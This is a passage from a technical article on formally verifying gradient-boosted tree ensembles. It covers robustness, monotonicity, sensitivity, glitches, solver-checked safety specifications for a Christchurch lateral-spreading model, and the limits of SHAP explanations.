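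Rounding moves sites across this threshold in only one direction. If a database stores distances to the nearest tenth of a kilometre, a site at 960 metres is stored as 1.0 and fails the test "below 1.0". A site at 1,040 metres is also stored as 1.0, but it would have failed the test anyway. With the same even spread of sites, rounding moves 2.5% of them across the threshold, and the model predicts a lower risk for every one of them. This is a particular problem if the training data had exact distances, because the model was then not trained on rounded ones.

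Errors in several features can also add up. Near the point where all three thresholds meet, tiny changes in groundwater, shaking and distance can together lower the score from 0.70 to −0.40 and the probability from 67% to 40%, a larger drop than any one feature could cause.

### Random noise and deliberate attacks

An attacker looks for the worst combination of feature changes, which random errors rarely produce. Suppose a case has a score of 0.58 and 20 features that each lie close to a threshold, and crossing any one threshold lowers the score by 0.05. An attacker who can nudge all 20 features brings the score down to −0.42. If independent measurement errors push each feature across its threshold with a probability of one in four, the score falls by only 0.25 on average. The decision changes only if at least 12 features cross, which happens in about one in 1,100 cases. A system that scores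 10,000 such cases a day would still get about nine decisions wrong each day this way.

Whether to plan for the worst case depends on who controls the inputs. Spammers can rewrite a message until it passes a filter, and *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) measures the attacker's effort by the size of the change. When a pressure sensor drifts, the error is not deliberate. For such a system, a proof that the model withstands every small change is stronger than random noise requires, but it can be made without knowing how the errors are distributed.

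### Robustness, monotonicity and sensitivity

Write c(x) for the model's decision on input x, s(x) for its score and q(x) for its probability of a yes. The model is locally robust at x, for a distance ε, if

$$c(x')=c(x)\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

The minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest change to the input that produces a different decision. Chen and colleagues compute it or a lower bound on it. For a site with groundwater at 3 metres, shaking of 0.45 g and a river bank 0.9 kilometres away, it is 0.1, because the decision changes only when the distance to the bank increases to 1.0 kilometre.

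The result depends on how distance is measured. L0 counts the features that change, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change in any one feature. The last three also depend on units. A change of 0.1 could be ten centimetres of groundwater, a hundred metres of distance or a large difference in shaking, so engineers have to rescale the features before a single ε makes sense for all of them.

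Global robustness requires that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same decision. If the inputs can vary continuously, no model that gives both decisions can satisfy this, because the decision must change somewhere along a straight line from a yes to a no, and two points on either side of that change can be arbitrarily close together. A workable requirement has to be weaker. One option is to forbid nearby inputs from getting opposite decisions that are both confident, for example one probability above 70% and the other below 30%. The two-tree model meets this requirement because its probabilities never go above 67% or below 40%. Another option is to measure the share of test cases at which the model is locally robust, which Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) call adversarial accuracy in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*.

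Monotonicity concerns the direction of a change and ignores its size. A model is increasing in feature i if

$$x_i\le x'_i \ \text{ and }\ x_j=x'_j \text{ for all } j\ne i \quad\text{imply}\quad s(x)\le s(x')$$

For a decreasing feature, the last inequality reverses. The two-tree model is increasing in shaking and decreasing in both groundwater depth and distance to the bank, as an engineer would expect. Its prediction still jumps at 1.0 kilometre from the bank, so monotonicity does not imply robustness. Kumar's full model violates monotonicity in the regions where its predicted risk falls as shaking gets stronger.

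Sensitivity is about whether changing only certain features can reverse a decision. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, define it for a chosen set of features F and a confidence gap, written here as κ. The model is sensitive to F if two inputs x and x′ exist such that

$$x_j=x'_j \text{ for all } j\notin F,\qquad q(x)\ge\tfrac12+\kappa,\qquad q(x')\le\tfrac12-\kappa$$

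The features in F may change by any amount, which is the main difference from robustness. If F contains only a patient's sex or a ward code, researchers can use the definition to check whether that feature alone can ever decide the outcome, so they also use it as a test of fairness.

The gap excludes trivial reversals. In a small model that recommends television shows, Ahmad and colleagues change one feature from 14 to 17, and the score rises from −1.1 to 0.7. Changing another feature from 6 to 8 lowers the score from 10.1 to −9.9, so the predicted probability of a yes falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. In the two-tree model, changing shaking alone can reverse a decision only where groundwater is shallow and the bank is far away, and the probability there goes from exactly 50% to 55%. The model is therefore not sensitive to shaking for any κ above zero, but it is sensitive to distance for κ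 = 0.06.

A single pair of inputs shows that a model is sensitive somewhere, but not how often. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts the regions of the input space from which changing the chosen features can move the score by more than a set amount. The change may cross only a limited number of thresholds. In the two-tree model, if the change may cross one threshold and the score must move by more than 0.43, all eight boxes are sensitive to distance, four to groundwater and none to shaking.

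Naik and colleagues used such counts to compare income-prediction models trained on United States census data. Models with a heavier penalty on the absolute size of leaf values tended to have fewer sensitive regions, at about the same accuracy. Each region counts equally whether it contains thousands of people or none, so the counts do not show how many people a reversal could affect.

### A reversal built from two small trees

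Two trees with one split each are enough to make a decision change and then change back. The first tree steps from −0.1 to 0.2 at x = 0.40, and the second steps from 0 to −0.3 at x = 0.41.

| x | First tree | Second tree | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.40 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | no |
| 0.40 to just below 0.41 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | yes |
| 0.41 or more | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 | no |

Each tree is monotone, one rising and the other falling. The reversal appears only in their sum, so checking the trees one at a time would miss it.

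Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, call such a reversal a glitch. It consists of three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ only in feature i, with x in the middle, such that the output at x is either higher than both of the others or lower than both. The magnitude of the glitch is

$$\frac{\min\{|s(x)-s(x^-)|,\ |s(x)-s(x^+)|\}}{x_i^+-x_i^-}$$

The numerator is the smaller of the two jumps, and the denominator is the distance between the two outer inputs. In the example, both jumps are 0.3 and the outer inputs can be barely more than 0.01 apart, so the magnitude is close to 30. If the second threshold were at 0.50, the magnitude would be close to 3. For a yes-or-no decision, Chandra and colleagues also give a simpler version, in which the two outer inputs get the same decision, the middle one gets the other, and all three lie within a small distance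 ε.

They prove that a monotone model has no glitches, and that if the output can change by at most L per unit of input, no glitch has a magnitude above L/2. The second result gives no bound for trees, because their output changes in steps and so has no finite L. They also state that the two thresholds behind a glitch must belong to different trees, but a single tree that tests x at 0.40 and again at 0.41 can produce the same three scores. Their proof shows only that two different thresholds must exist.

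The next table compares the properties on the two-tree model and on the pair of one-split trees.

| Property | What violates it | Two-tree model | One-split trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness at x | An input within ε of x with a different decision | Violated near the boundary | Violated near the boundary |
| Global robustness | Any two inputs within ε with different decisions | Violated | Violated |
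| Monotonicity in a feature | Two inputs, any distance apart in that feature, with outputs in the wrong order | Holds for all three features | Violated |
| No sensitivity to F | Two inputs, any distance apart in F, with opposite decisions and the required gap | Violated for distance, κ = 0.06 | Violated for x, κ = 0.02 |
| No glitches | A reversal of the output over a short range of one feature | Holds | Violated |

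A model can violate monotonicity without having a glitch, meaning a sudden reversal. Patients with a very low or very high body temperature have a high risk of death, so a good model's predicted risk falls and then increases as temperature rises over many degrees. The same fall and increase within a tenth of a degree would be suspicious.

### What attacks on tree ensembles found

Kantchelian and colleagues were the first to compute exact minimal perturbations for boosted trees. They trained models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in images of 784 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. An XGBoost model with 1,000 trees misclassified only 0.25% of the test images, about five of 1,990. For each of 100 images that every model classified correctly, the researchers searched for the smallest change that would cause an error. The XGBoost model and a random forest were the least robust on all four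 distance measures, and tiny changes in L1 or L2 distance were enough to cause errors.

For the trees and the linear models, a solver found the smallest change that would fool the model. For a neural network and a support vector machine, the researchers had only the best attack they could find, so those two models may have been easier to fool than they looked. The main result does not depend on this difference, because the trees also did worse than other models for which the minimum was exact. When the researchers trained a new XGBoost model to resist changes to a limited number of pixels, it became very robust in L0 distance but less robust than the original in the other three distances, so a claim that a model is robust has to name the distance.

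*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) used a faster search to measure perturbations for larger models. Across 500 test examples, the average L2 change that made ordinary boosted trees misclassify an example was about 0.08 on handwritten digits and 0.008 on HIGGS, a table of simulated particle collisions. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, an L2 change of 0.08 would alter each by about 0.003, less than one of the 256 grey levels in an image file. An actual attack on trees changes only the pixels whose thresholds it needs to cross.

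These averages are upper limits, because a better search might find smaller changes. A weak search can make a model look far more robust than it is. When Zhang and colleagues moved one feature at a time, the average change on the digits was 0.229, nearly three times the average from their most thorough search. On a ten-digit model for which a solver could compute the true minimum, one general-purpose attack found L∞ changes about 14 times that minimum.

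Pixels are also an easy case for an attacker, since there are hundreds of them, all on the same scale. Gerlach and colleagues studied tabular data and noted that earlier work had chosen its perturbation sizes arbitrarily. For each dataset, they searched for the L∞ perturbation size at which an attacker could make a random forest misclassify about 10% of the cases it would otherwise get right. On census, credit and fraud data, this size tended to shrink as the trees got deeper, so deeper forests were easier to fool. A radar dataset with 351 rows showed no clear pattern. Once a forest had enough trees, adding more made little difference. These were random forests with ordinary training, and boosted trees might behave differently because they are normally shallow.

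### Violations in two trained models

A test that finds many violations does not show how many of them are errors. Chandra and colleagues tried to separate the two on ijcnn1, a standard benchmark with 22 features. They used a pretrained model of 60 trees from Chen and colleagues' benchmark set, in the version trained to be robust, and searched within a distance of 0.004 of 2,200 test points. Chen and colleagues' verification tool found 258 robustness violations. Chandra and colleagues then looked at the labels of the training cases inside each of these small neighbourhoods:

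- In 35 neighbourhoods, two training cases had different labels, so a change of decision was to be expected.
- In 137, there were at least two training cases and they all had the same label, so the change was unexpected.
- In the other 86, there were too few training cases to compare.

Over half of the violations were therefore unexpected, and only 14% were clearly consistent with the data. This classification is rough because it assumes that the training labels contain no errors. If two nearly identical cases have different labels, one label may simply be wrong. The share of expected violations also ranged from 0% to 100% across the ten models the researchers tested this way, so the figures for ijcnn1 may not be typical.

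The same test found 34 glitches in this model. In the version with ordinary training, it found 31 glitches and 396 robustness violations. The robustly trained model had about a third fewer violations but no fewer glitches, which suggests that the two faults need separate checks.

The researchers also searched whole models for glitches and found them in almost every model, including in 12 of the 22 features of ijcnn1. But they counted any reversal with a magnitude above 0.001, on features scaled from 0 to 1. With a limit this low, a gentle U-shaped effect over a feature's entire range would count if it changed the decision and then changed it back. The search therefore shows that reversals are common, but it doesn't establish whether sharp reversals are common.

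Their second case is clearly sharp. They trained an XGBoost model to predict whether a breast lump is malignant from measurements of cell nuclei in a needle sample. One feature, mean concave points, describes dents in the outline of the nuclei, and higher values usually point to cancer. With all the other features fixed, the model gave these outputs:

| Mean concave points | Predicted likelihood of malignancy |
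|---|---|
| 0.05069 | 80% |
| 0.05259 | 29% |
| 0.05390 | 71% |

The feature rises by only 6% from the first row to the last. Three oncologists independently judged the reversal to be an anomaly. A doctor who saw only the middle result might send the patient home.

Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches arise where training data are sparse, but they have not tested this. Their explanation would fit how boosting works, because the value of a leaf with few cases depends on which cases happen to fall in it, and a later tree may split the same feature at a slightly different threshold. If they are right, glitches should be rarer where training data are dense, which they could check with their own tool.

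### When a jump is correct

Many real rules have a cut-off. Chandra and colleagues give the example of a university that admits students above a certain grade. Two applicants with almost the same grade can get different decisions, and a model that smoothed out this difference would be wrong about the rule. Treatment guidelines and pressure limits work the same way. For such a feature, a robustness violation at the cut-off is not a fault, and it is more useful to check whether the model has put the threshold in the right place.

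Glitches are harder to defend in this way. If the university rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65, no single cut-off can explain its decisions. But some physical effects do occur only in a narrow band. A rotating shaft may vibrate dangerously near one speed and run smoothly slightly below or above it, so a model of its failures should predict that risk rises and then falls as speed increases. Judging whether the band in the model is the real one requires knowledge of the machine.

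A model that has learned the correct cut-off can still give the wrong answer because of measurement error. If the true limit for a pump seal is 40 bar and the gauge is accurate to within 1 bar, the pressure could be above the limit when the gauge reads 39.8. One remedy is to run the model on several values within the gauge's margin of error and send the case to a person if the decisions differ.

### Counterexamples that could never occur

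A search over all possible inputs often returns one that no real case could match. In the breast cancer example, the listed input has a standard error of −0.6 for the radius of the nuclei, and a standard error cannot be negative. This may be harmless, because XGBoost places its thresholds between training values, which are all positive here. Replacing the −0.6 with the smallest radius error in the training data should therefore not change the model's outputs. A more serious contradiction is that the input has a mean nuclear area of 698.8 but a "worst" area, the average for the largest nuclei, of only 653.59. A patient with consistent measurements may lie in the same box, but the researchers do not report one. The oncologists' judgement shows that the pattern makes no medical sense, but it remains open whether any patient would ever meet it.

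In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) direct the search toward realistic inputs by preferring feature values that are common in the data and excluding boxes, defined by up to three features, that contain no training cases. Because the model's output is constant throughout the region containing the counterexample, they measure the distance from the data to that whole region rather than to the point the solver returns. Using both methods reduced the average distance from 0.57 to 0.17, and in about 86% of comparisons the counterexample was closer to the data than the one found by an ordinary search.

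In a diabetes model, the ordinary search found that blood pressure alone could reverse the prediction for an 81-year-old with 17 pregnancies and a body mass index of 67.1. The new search found a reversal between blood pressures of 70 and 79 for a 21-year-old with no pregnancies, a glucose level of 139 and a body mass index of 32.75. The training data contain a very similar woman, also aged 21, with a glucose level of 132 and a body mass index of 32.4. One person's blood pressure readings can easily vary by nine points in a day, so this counterexample deserves attention. Both the counterexample and the similar woman's record have zeros for insulin and skin thickness, which stand for missing measurements in this dataset.

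The method treats features as independent when estimating which values are common, so it allows some impossible combinations. In one pair from the census data, a person is recorded as both female and a husband, although the pair's distance from the data is only 0.019. The definition of sensitivity can also require such a combination. Testing whether sex alone changes a prediction means keeping every other feature fixed, so a man recorded as a husband becomes a woman recorded as a husband. A fairer test would also change the relationship to "wife", which requires including both features in F and excluding the contradictory pairs.

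Distance from the training data is not enough reason to dismiss a counterexample. An attacker may be able to submit an unusual input on purpose, and a broken sensor or a new group of patients can produce one by accident. The instrument reading of 196 for shaking, instead of 0.2, would have looked impossible to anyone who had only seen the training data. Contradictory inputs, such as a negative standard error, can be excluded safely if the software rejects those records before they reach the model, which would otherwise score them.

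## Checking a safety requirement with a solver

Kumar tested an XGBoost model of lateral spreading on 1.6 billion evenly spaced inputs, looking for a site where the model predicts spreading despite shaking below 0.35 g and a distance of more than 2.5 kilometres from a river bank. The test took about three minutes and found no such site. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a logical formula containing arithmetic, found one in 0.19 seconds.

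The test missed these predictions because it tried only 200 values of each feature. Its grid went from 2.497 to 2.513 kilometres in one step, and the predictions occur at distances between 2.500 and 2.505. A grid based on the model's thresholds would have found them, because the output is constant on each box and testing one input per box covers every case. That may be practical with four features, but with forty there would be too many boxes. A solver gives the same certainty by ruling out many boxes at once.

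No tool can decide for every program whether it is correct. Urban and Miné (2021) explain in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that a verification tool must therefore rely on some human help, handle only some programs, or sometimes fail to approve a correct one. Tree ensembles, however, have no loops and a finite number of thresholds, so a solver can in principle settle any requirement built from linear comparisons, though this may take a very long time.

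### From a requirement to a formula

Suppose an engineer requires that the two-tree model never predict spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 metres. The check has six steps:

1. Write the requirement as a statement about all inputs. With s for the score and X for the set of allowed inputs, it is

$$\forall (g,p,l)\in X:\quad g>5\ \Rightarrow\ s(g,p,l)\le 0$$

2. Negate it. The requirement fails exactly when some input has g > 5 and a score above zero.
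3. Encode each tree as nested if-then-else terms, where If(c, a, b) equals a when c is true and b otherwise:

$$h_1=\text{If}\big(g\ge 2.5,\ \text{If}(p\ge 0.42,\ 0.05,\ -0.1),\ \text{If}(p\ge 0.42,\ 0.5,\ 0.3)\big)$$

$$h_2=\text{If}(l\ge 1.0,\ -0.3,\ 0.2)$$

4. Add the trees' outputs and the starting score, which is zero here, so s = h₁ + h₂.
5. Bound the inputs. In Kumar's data, groundwater depth runs from 0.37 to 6.05 metres, distance from 0 to 3.29 kilometres and shaking from 0.33 to 0.57 g.
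6. Ask the solver for values that satisfy the negated requirement, the tree formulas and the bounds together.

Since g is above 5, the solver discards the half of tree 1 where g is below 2.5. The remaining leaves are −0.1 and 0.05. With strong shaking and a river bank less than a kilometre away, the score is 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25. The solver finds that the formula is satisfiable and returns a counterexample, such as g = 5.5, l = 0.5 and p = 0.45, so the model violates the requirement.

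If the engineer limits the requirement to sites at least a kilometre from a river bank, tree 2 can only contribute −0.3, and the highest possible score is −0.25. No values satisfy the negated requirement, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that the narrower requirement holds for every input within the bounds.

Kumar encoded the full model of 100 trees and 2,380 leaves in the same way and used the Z3 solver. The encoding has to match XGBoost's rounding and include the starting score, which XGBoost stores separately from the trees. Kumar confirmed every counterexample by running it through the original model. A proof can't be confirmed this way because it provides no input to run, so its value depends on the encoding being correct. Urban and Miné say verification tools should make such assumptions explicit.

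Kumar's proofs apply only within the stated bounds, which contain 7,289 of the 7,291 sites. A proof for trees can extend beyond these bounds if every threshold lies within them. Shaking of 2 g then gets the same score as 0.57 g, so a proof of the groundwater requirement covers both.

### Four requirements for the Christchurch model

The 7,291 sites come from the earthquake that struck Christchurch, New Zealand, in February 2011. A site counts as spreading if remote sensing showed that the ground moved more than 0.3 metres. Kumar used groundwater depth, shaking, distance to the nearest free face and ground slope as features, and wrote four specifications:

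| Specification | Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A | No predicted spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 m | Surface signs of liquefaction become negligible below 3–4 m |
| B | Stronger shaking never lowers the score if the other features stay the same | Soil dynamics |
| C | No predicted spreading more than 2.5 km from a free face with shaking below 0.35 g | No documented spreading in Christchurch that far away, or confirmed spreading below 0.37 g |
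| D | The same as C, but only where the slope is below 0.1% | Flat ground also removes the pull of a slope |

Any model that satisfies C also satisfies D. Kumar included D to see whether a failure of C extends to flat ground.

Kumar then checked XGBoost models and explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which are boosted models whose terms each use only one or two features. The constrained XGBoost model had monotone constraints on groundwater, distance and shaking, and the fully constrained EBM had them on all four features.

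| Model | A | B | C | D | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | fails | fails | fails | fails | 82.5% |
| XGBoost, monotone | fails | proved | fails | fails | 69.3% |
| EBM, unconstrained | fails | fails | fails | fails | 80.1% |
| EBM, monotone in shaking only | fails | proved | fails | fails | 70.5% |
| EBM, fully constrained | fails | proved | proved | proved | 67.2% |

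The drop in accuracy is large. A rule that always predicts "no" is right about 58% of the time, because 58% of the sites did not spread. Unconstrained XGBoost improves on that by about 24 percentage points, while the monotone version improves on it by only about 11.

The monotone models still fail A because a constraint fixes the direction in which the score changes but not its value. The score can fall as groundwater gets deeper and still be above zero at 5 metres. For example, the constrained XGBoost model predicts spreading at a site with groundwater at 5.014 metres and a river 11 metres away.

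### How serious the violations are

A solver stops at the first violation it finds, which may not be the worst. For unconstrained XGBoost, it returned a seemingly marginal violation, a site with groundwater at 5.001 metres and a 52% probability of spreading. Kumar also describes a site at 5.65 metres for which the model predicts a 91% probability. An engineer can search for severe violations by asking the solver for a score above 2 (a probability of 88%) instead of a score above 0.

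Kumar repeated the check of A with seven groundwater depth limits from 3 to 6 metres, and the model failed at all of them. The failure at 6 metres implies the other six, because a site that violates the requirement at that limit also violates it at every shallower one. It also shows that the model's failure did not depend on the choice of 5 metres.

The violation of C is much smaller. It occupies a strip five metres wide, just past the 2.5-kilometre limit, where the slope is below 0.05%. The same model would apparently have passed with a limit of 2.51 kilometres. A table that lists both A and C only as "fails" does not show this difference.

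For the fully constrained EBM, the solver found a violation of A with a predicted probability of 50.3%, which Kumar calls a thin margin. That site had a slope of 2.5% and shaking of 0.46 g. If the constraints hold for all four features, a steeper slope and stronger shaking can't lower the score and may raise it, so the worst violation could be more serious. It would then have to lie at the corner of the allowed inputs with groundwater just below 5 metres, zero distance to the river, the steepest slope and the strongest shaking. A single prediction at that corner would show how serious the worst violation is.

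Kumar also compared 33 model variants: 24 XGBoost models with different depths and numbers of trees, half of them constrained, and nine EBMs. This comparison used sampling rather than proof, checking 120 combinations of the other features for each model to see whether the prediction ever fell as shaking rose. The unconstrained XGBoost models failed on all 120 combinations, with accuracies from 74.0% to 84.2%. The constrained XGBoost models passed on all 120, with accuracies from 68.3% to 70.0%. No variant passed on all 120 and had an accuracy above 80%.

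But every constrained XGBoost model had limits on three features at once, so these results don't show how much each limit reduces accuracy. For the most accurate EBM, constraining shaking alone reduced accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, and constraining all four features reduced it by 12.9.

### Solving times and a proof tree by tree

Each check of the unconstrained XGBoost model took less than a second. The EBM is easier for people to read but took longer to verify. Kumar needed 1,331 seconds, about 22 minutes, to find the EBM's violation of C. The EBM's curves and two-feature tables became roughly 26,000 if-then-else terms, compared with 2,280 tests in the XGBoost model.

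Specification B is harder to check directly because it compares two inputs. The formula must include two copies of the model, one for each input. The inputs have the same groundwater, distance and slope but different shaking, and the solver looks for a pair in which the stronger shaking gets the lower score. For the monotone XGBoost model, the solver took 480 seconds to prove that no such pair exists.

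Kumar found a much faster proof. If no tree's output falls as shaking rises, their sum can't fall either, so the solver can check one tree at a time. All 100 checks took 0.6 seconds in total. In the two-tree model, stronger shaking raises tree 1's output from 0.3 to 0.5 or from −0.1 to 0.05, and tree 2 does not test shaking, so the score never falls.

Checking each tree separately can prove monotonicity but can't disprove it. If one tree rises by 0.3 at a threshold and another falls by 0.2 at the same threshold, the second tree fails the check but the total still rises. The method suits models trained with monotone constraints because the training software applies the constraint inside each tree. The proof then confirms that the software applied it correctly.

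### Why SHAP ranked the offending feature last

The SHAP method divides a prediction among the features. As Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2024) describe in *Explainable AI models for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral spreading*, SHAP starts from the average prediction and reveals a case's features one at a time, filling in the unknown ones with values from the dataset. A feature's SHAP value is the change in the expected prediction when that feature is revealed, averaged over every possible order.

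In the two-tree model, a site with groundwater at 1.5 metres, shaking of 0.45 g and a river bank 1.5 kilometres away has a score of 0.20, so the model predicts spreading. If half of the data lie on each side of every threshold, independently of the other features, the average score is about 0.14. Revealing the distance changes tree 2 from its average of −0.05 to −0.3, so distance has a SHAP value of −0.25. Revealing the shaking adds 0.09 if groundwater is still unknown and 0.10 if it is known, so shaking has a SHAP value of about 0.09, the average of the two. Groundwater has a SHAP value of 0.22. The three values add up to 0.06, the difference between 0.20 and 0.14.

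Kumar applied SHAP to the site with groundwater at 5.65 metres and a predicted probability of 91%, which violates specification A:

| Feature | Value at the site | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to free face | 1.21 km | +1.67 |
| Shaking | 0.51 g | +0.61 |
| Slope | 4.86% | +0.52 |
| Groundwater depth | 5.65 m | −0.12 |

Groundwater ranks last because SHAP measures how much each feature contributed to the model's prediction. Under the specification, groundwater this deep should outweigh everything else, but it barely affected the prediction. A feature that wrongly has little effect will tend to have a small SHAP value, so ranking features by the size of their SHAP values puts this kind of fault at the bottom of the list.

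Kumar suggests that an engineer would read the table as "close to a free face, strong shaking, steep slope" and accept the prediction. A careful engineer might object that 1.21 kilometres is not close. In the 2024 model by Hsiao and colleagues, a site 465 metres from the river got only +0.62 for distance. So the SHAP values contained a warning sign, but about a different feature.

SHAP can still help people find faults. Hsiao and colleagues plotted SHAP values for every site and discovered that strong shaking often lowered the predicted risk. This problem led to specification B. But the plot covers only sites in the dataset, so a plot without this pattern would not have proved that the fault was absent.

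### Explanations that a solver proves sufficient

A solver can find out which features are enough to guarantee a decision. An abductive explanation is a set of feature values that forces the decision whatever the other features are, with no unnecessary feature in the set. For the site with a score of 0.20, the procedure starts with all three features fixed and tries to free each one in turn:

- With distance free, the score is 0.70 or 0.20. The decision is always yes, so distance is unnecessary.
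- With shaking free as well, weak shaking and a distant river bank give a score of 0.00, which is a no. Shaking must stay fixed.
- With groundwater free instead, deep groundwater and a distant river bank give −0.25, so groundwater must stay fixed too.

The explanation is therefore groundwater at 1.5 metres and shaking of 0.45 g. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the number of solver checks grows only in proportion to the number of features. Finding the explanation with the fewest features is harder.

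Distance had the largest absolute SHAP value at this site, yet no change in distance could alter the decision. Both results are correct, because SHAP divided the score among the features, while the solver explained the decision. The mismatch can also occur when both methods explain the decision. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives an example in which the feature with the largest Shapley value, the quantity that SHAP estimates, appears in no abductive explanation. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misleading rankings exist for yes-or-no functions of any number of variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) adds cases in which a feature that appears in an explanation has a SHAP value of zero. These proofs use specially constructed functions, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in trained models.

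For the counterexample with groundwater at 5.5 metres, the 0.5-kilometre distance to the river bank is enough by itself to determine the model's answer. This proves that no groundwater depth could have changed the answer, which an engineer would recognize as a fault. But someone has to look at that site to notice the fault, whereas a specification covers all sites at once.

Solvers can also test explanations from other methods. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) tested Anchor, which explains a prediction with a short rule found by trying variations of the case. For a pit viper, Anchor's rule was that an animal without hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad in the same dataset fits this rule, but the XGBoost model classified it as an amphibian. On two of five datasets, over 99% of Anchor's rules had a counterexample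 somewhere in the input space, and on two others over 80% did. Many of these counterexamples may be impossible cases, because the solver considered every combination of features.

A proved explanation guarantees the decision but not the model's confidence in it. In the two-tree model, a site with shallow groundwater, strong shaking and a river bank 0.8 kilometres away has a probability of 67%. The distance alone guarantees a yes, but it also covers sites with a probability of only 52%. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) describes a method that lets the user set a minimum confidence for the explanation to guarantee. With a minimum of 60%, the explanation would also have to include the shallow groundwater, which raises the guaranteed probability to 62%. In the paper's tests on boosted trees, explanations with such a guarantee were only modestly longer.

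### Who chooses the specifications

Kumar chose the four specifications to try out different kinds of formula, and recommends that local engineers set their own thresholds. Kumar's thresholds come partly from the Christchurch data, which provide little evidence about some of the rules. Only four training sites meet the conditions of specification C, and none of them spread. Even if half of all such sites spread, there would be a one in sixteen chance that none of four did, so the case for C depends on engineering knowledge.

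A model that always predicts "no" would satisfy all four specifications, because A, C and D each forbid a prediction of spreading and B allows a constant score. On a hazard map, a missed danger is usually worse than a false alarm, so a set of safety requirements should also specify where the model must predict spreading.

Such a rule is hard to write. For example, an engineer might require a warning wherever groundwater is shallower than 1.2 metres and shaking is above 0.51 g. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, found that only two of the 35 such sites in their training data had spread. They suspect that the soil at the others was a type that resists spreading. The model has no feature for soil type, so a rule about groundwater and shaking can't make an exception for it. Kumar suggests that a fuller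 set of specifications would draw on soil tests and the earthquake's magnitude and duration.

### Whether the lost accuracy was real skill

Unconstrained models predict Christchurch test sites better partly because they can learn that strong shaking goes with low risk. In the 2024 training data of Hsiao and colleagues, 83% of the sites with shaking above 0.52 g did not spread. Many of these sites were on higher ground, farther from the river. All the data come from one earthquake, so the level of shaking partly indicates where in the city a site is. A model can use it like a map coordinate, but another earthquake would shake the same places differently.

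Rathje and Durante (2020), in *On the Use of Machine Learning Techniques to Predict Lateral Spreading Displacement*, left shaking out of an earlier Christchurch model for a related reason. The shaking varied so little across the area that they thought including it could give misleading results. Their random forest used only groundwater, distance and slope, and was still 88% accurate on a smaller set of 1,702 sites.

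A model can be right for the wrong reason, as happened at site 2639, which is 90 metres from the river and had shaking of 0.52 g but did not spread. The original EBM of Hsiao and colleagues predicted this correctly because its term for distance and shaking subtracted 3.7 from the score. After they edited the model by hand to match physical expectations, the same term added 3.2, which made the prediction wrong. The edits lowered test accuracy from 80% to 75%. False alarms rose from 6.9% to 12.2% of all test sites, while missed cases fell from 13.2% to 12.8%.

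If soil type explains these exceptions, soil data should help. Hsiao, Rathje and Kumar (2025), in *Investigating the Effect of CPT in Lateral Spreading Prediction Using Explainable AI*, added compressed profiles from cone penetration tests, which use a probe to measure the soil's resistance at each depth. Accuracy rose from 79% to 83%, or about 20 more correct predictions in a test set of 505 sites. But when Hsiao and colleagues added simpler soil summaries in 2024, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.8%, and strong shaking still lowered the predicted risk. Missing soil data are therefore a plausible but unconfirmed cause of this reversed effect.

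Doubtful labels may also account for some of the lost accuracy. In one group of sites on higher ground, with shaking between 0.43 and 0.47 g, 77% were classed as spreading based on satellite images, but field records for the area describe minor liquefaction with no apparent sideways movement.

Much of the accuracy lost to the constraints therefore probably came from patterns specific to Christchurch in 2011, which would not help in another earthquake. Kumar's results can't confirm this because the training and test sites come from the same earthquake. Testing both models on another of the several strong earthquakes that hit Christchurch in 2010 and 2011 would change the shaking while keeping the soil largely the same.

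### Turning violations into an input filter

If retraining reduces accuracy too much, a team can keep the model and block the inputs on which it violates a safety requirement. The team needs to find all of these inputs, because blocking a single counterexample may leave countless others nearby. In *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges*, Sato, Kuruma and colleagues (2019) use a solver to find ranges that contain all the violating inputs.

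Their method starts from one counterexample and uses the solver to check whether another lies just above or below it along each feature. If one does, the method extends the range around the counterexample to include that slice, and continues until it finds no more violations in any direction. In the two-tree model, the range around g = 5.5, l = 0.5 and p = 0.45 would grow to cover all groundwater deeper than 5 metres, all distances below a kilometre and every level of shaking. The method then searches outside the range for another counterexample and repeats these steps until the solver proves that none remain.

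In larger models, violations rarely fill the whole range of inputs that the filter blocks, so the filter also blocks inputs for which the model meets the requirement. Sato and colleagues block fewer of these inputs by splitting the range into pieces and removing from the filter any piece that the solver proves free of violations.

Sato and colleagues tested the method on an XGBoost model of house prices with 100 trees of depth three and seven features. The solver proved in under two seconds that the model never predicts a price of $10 million or more. The model violated a second rule, that houses with at least 7,000 square feet of living space should cost at least $500,000. Finding the range of violations took 822 solver calls and about 18 minutes, and cutting that range into pieces reduced its volume by only 26%. With trees of depth four, the same search took nearly five hours. They consider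 the method practical for up to about 200 trees and depths below five, which excludes XGBoost's default depth of six.

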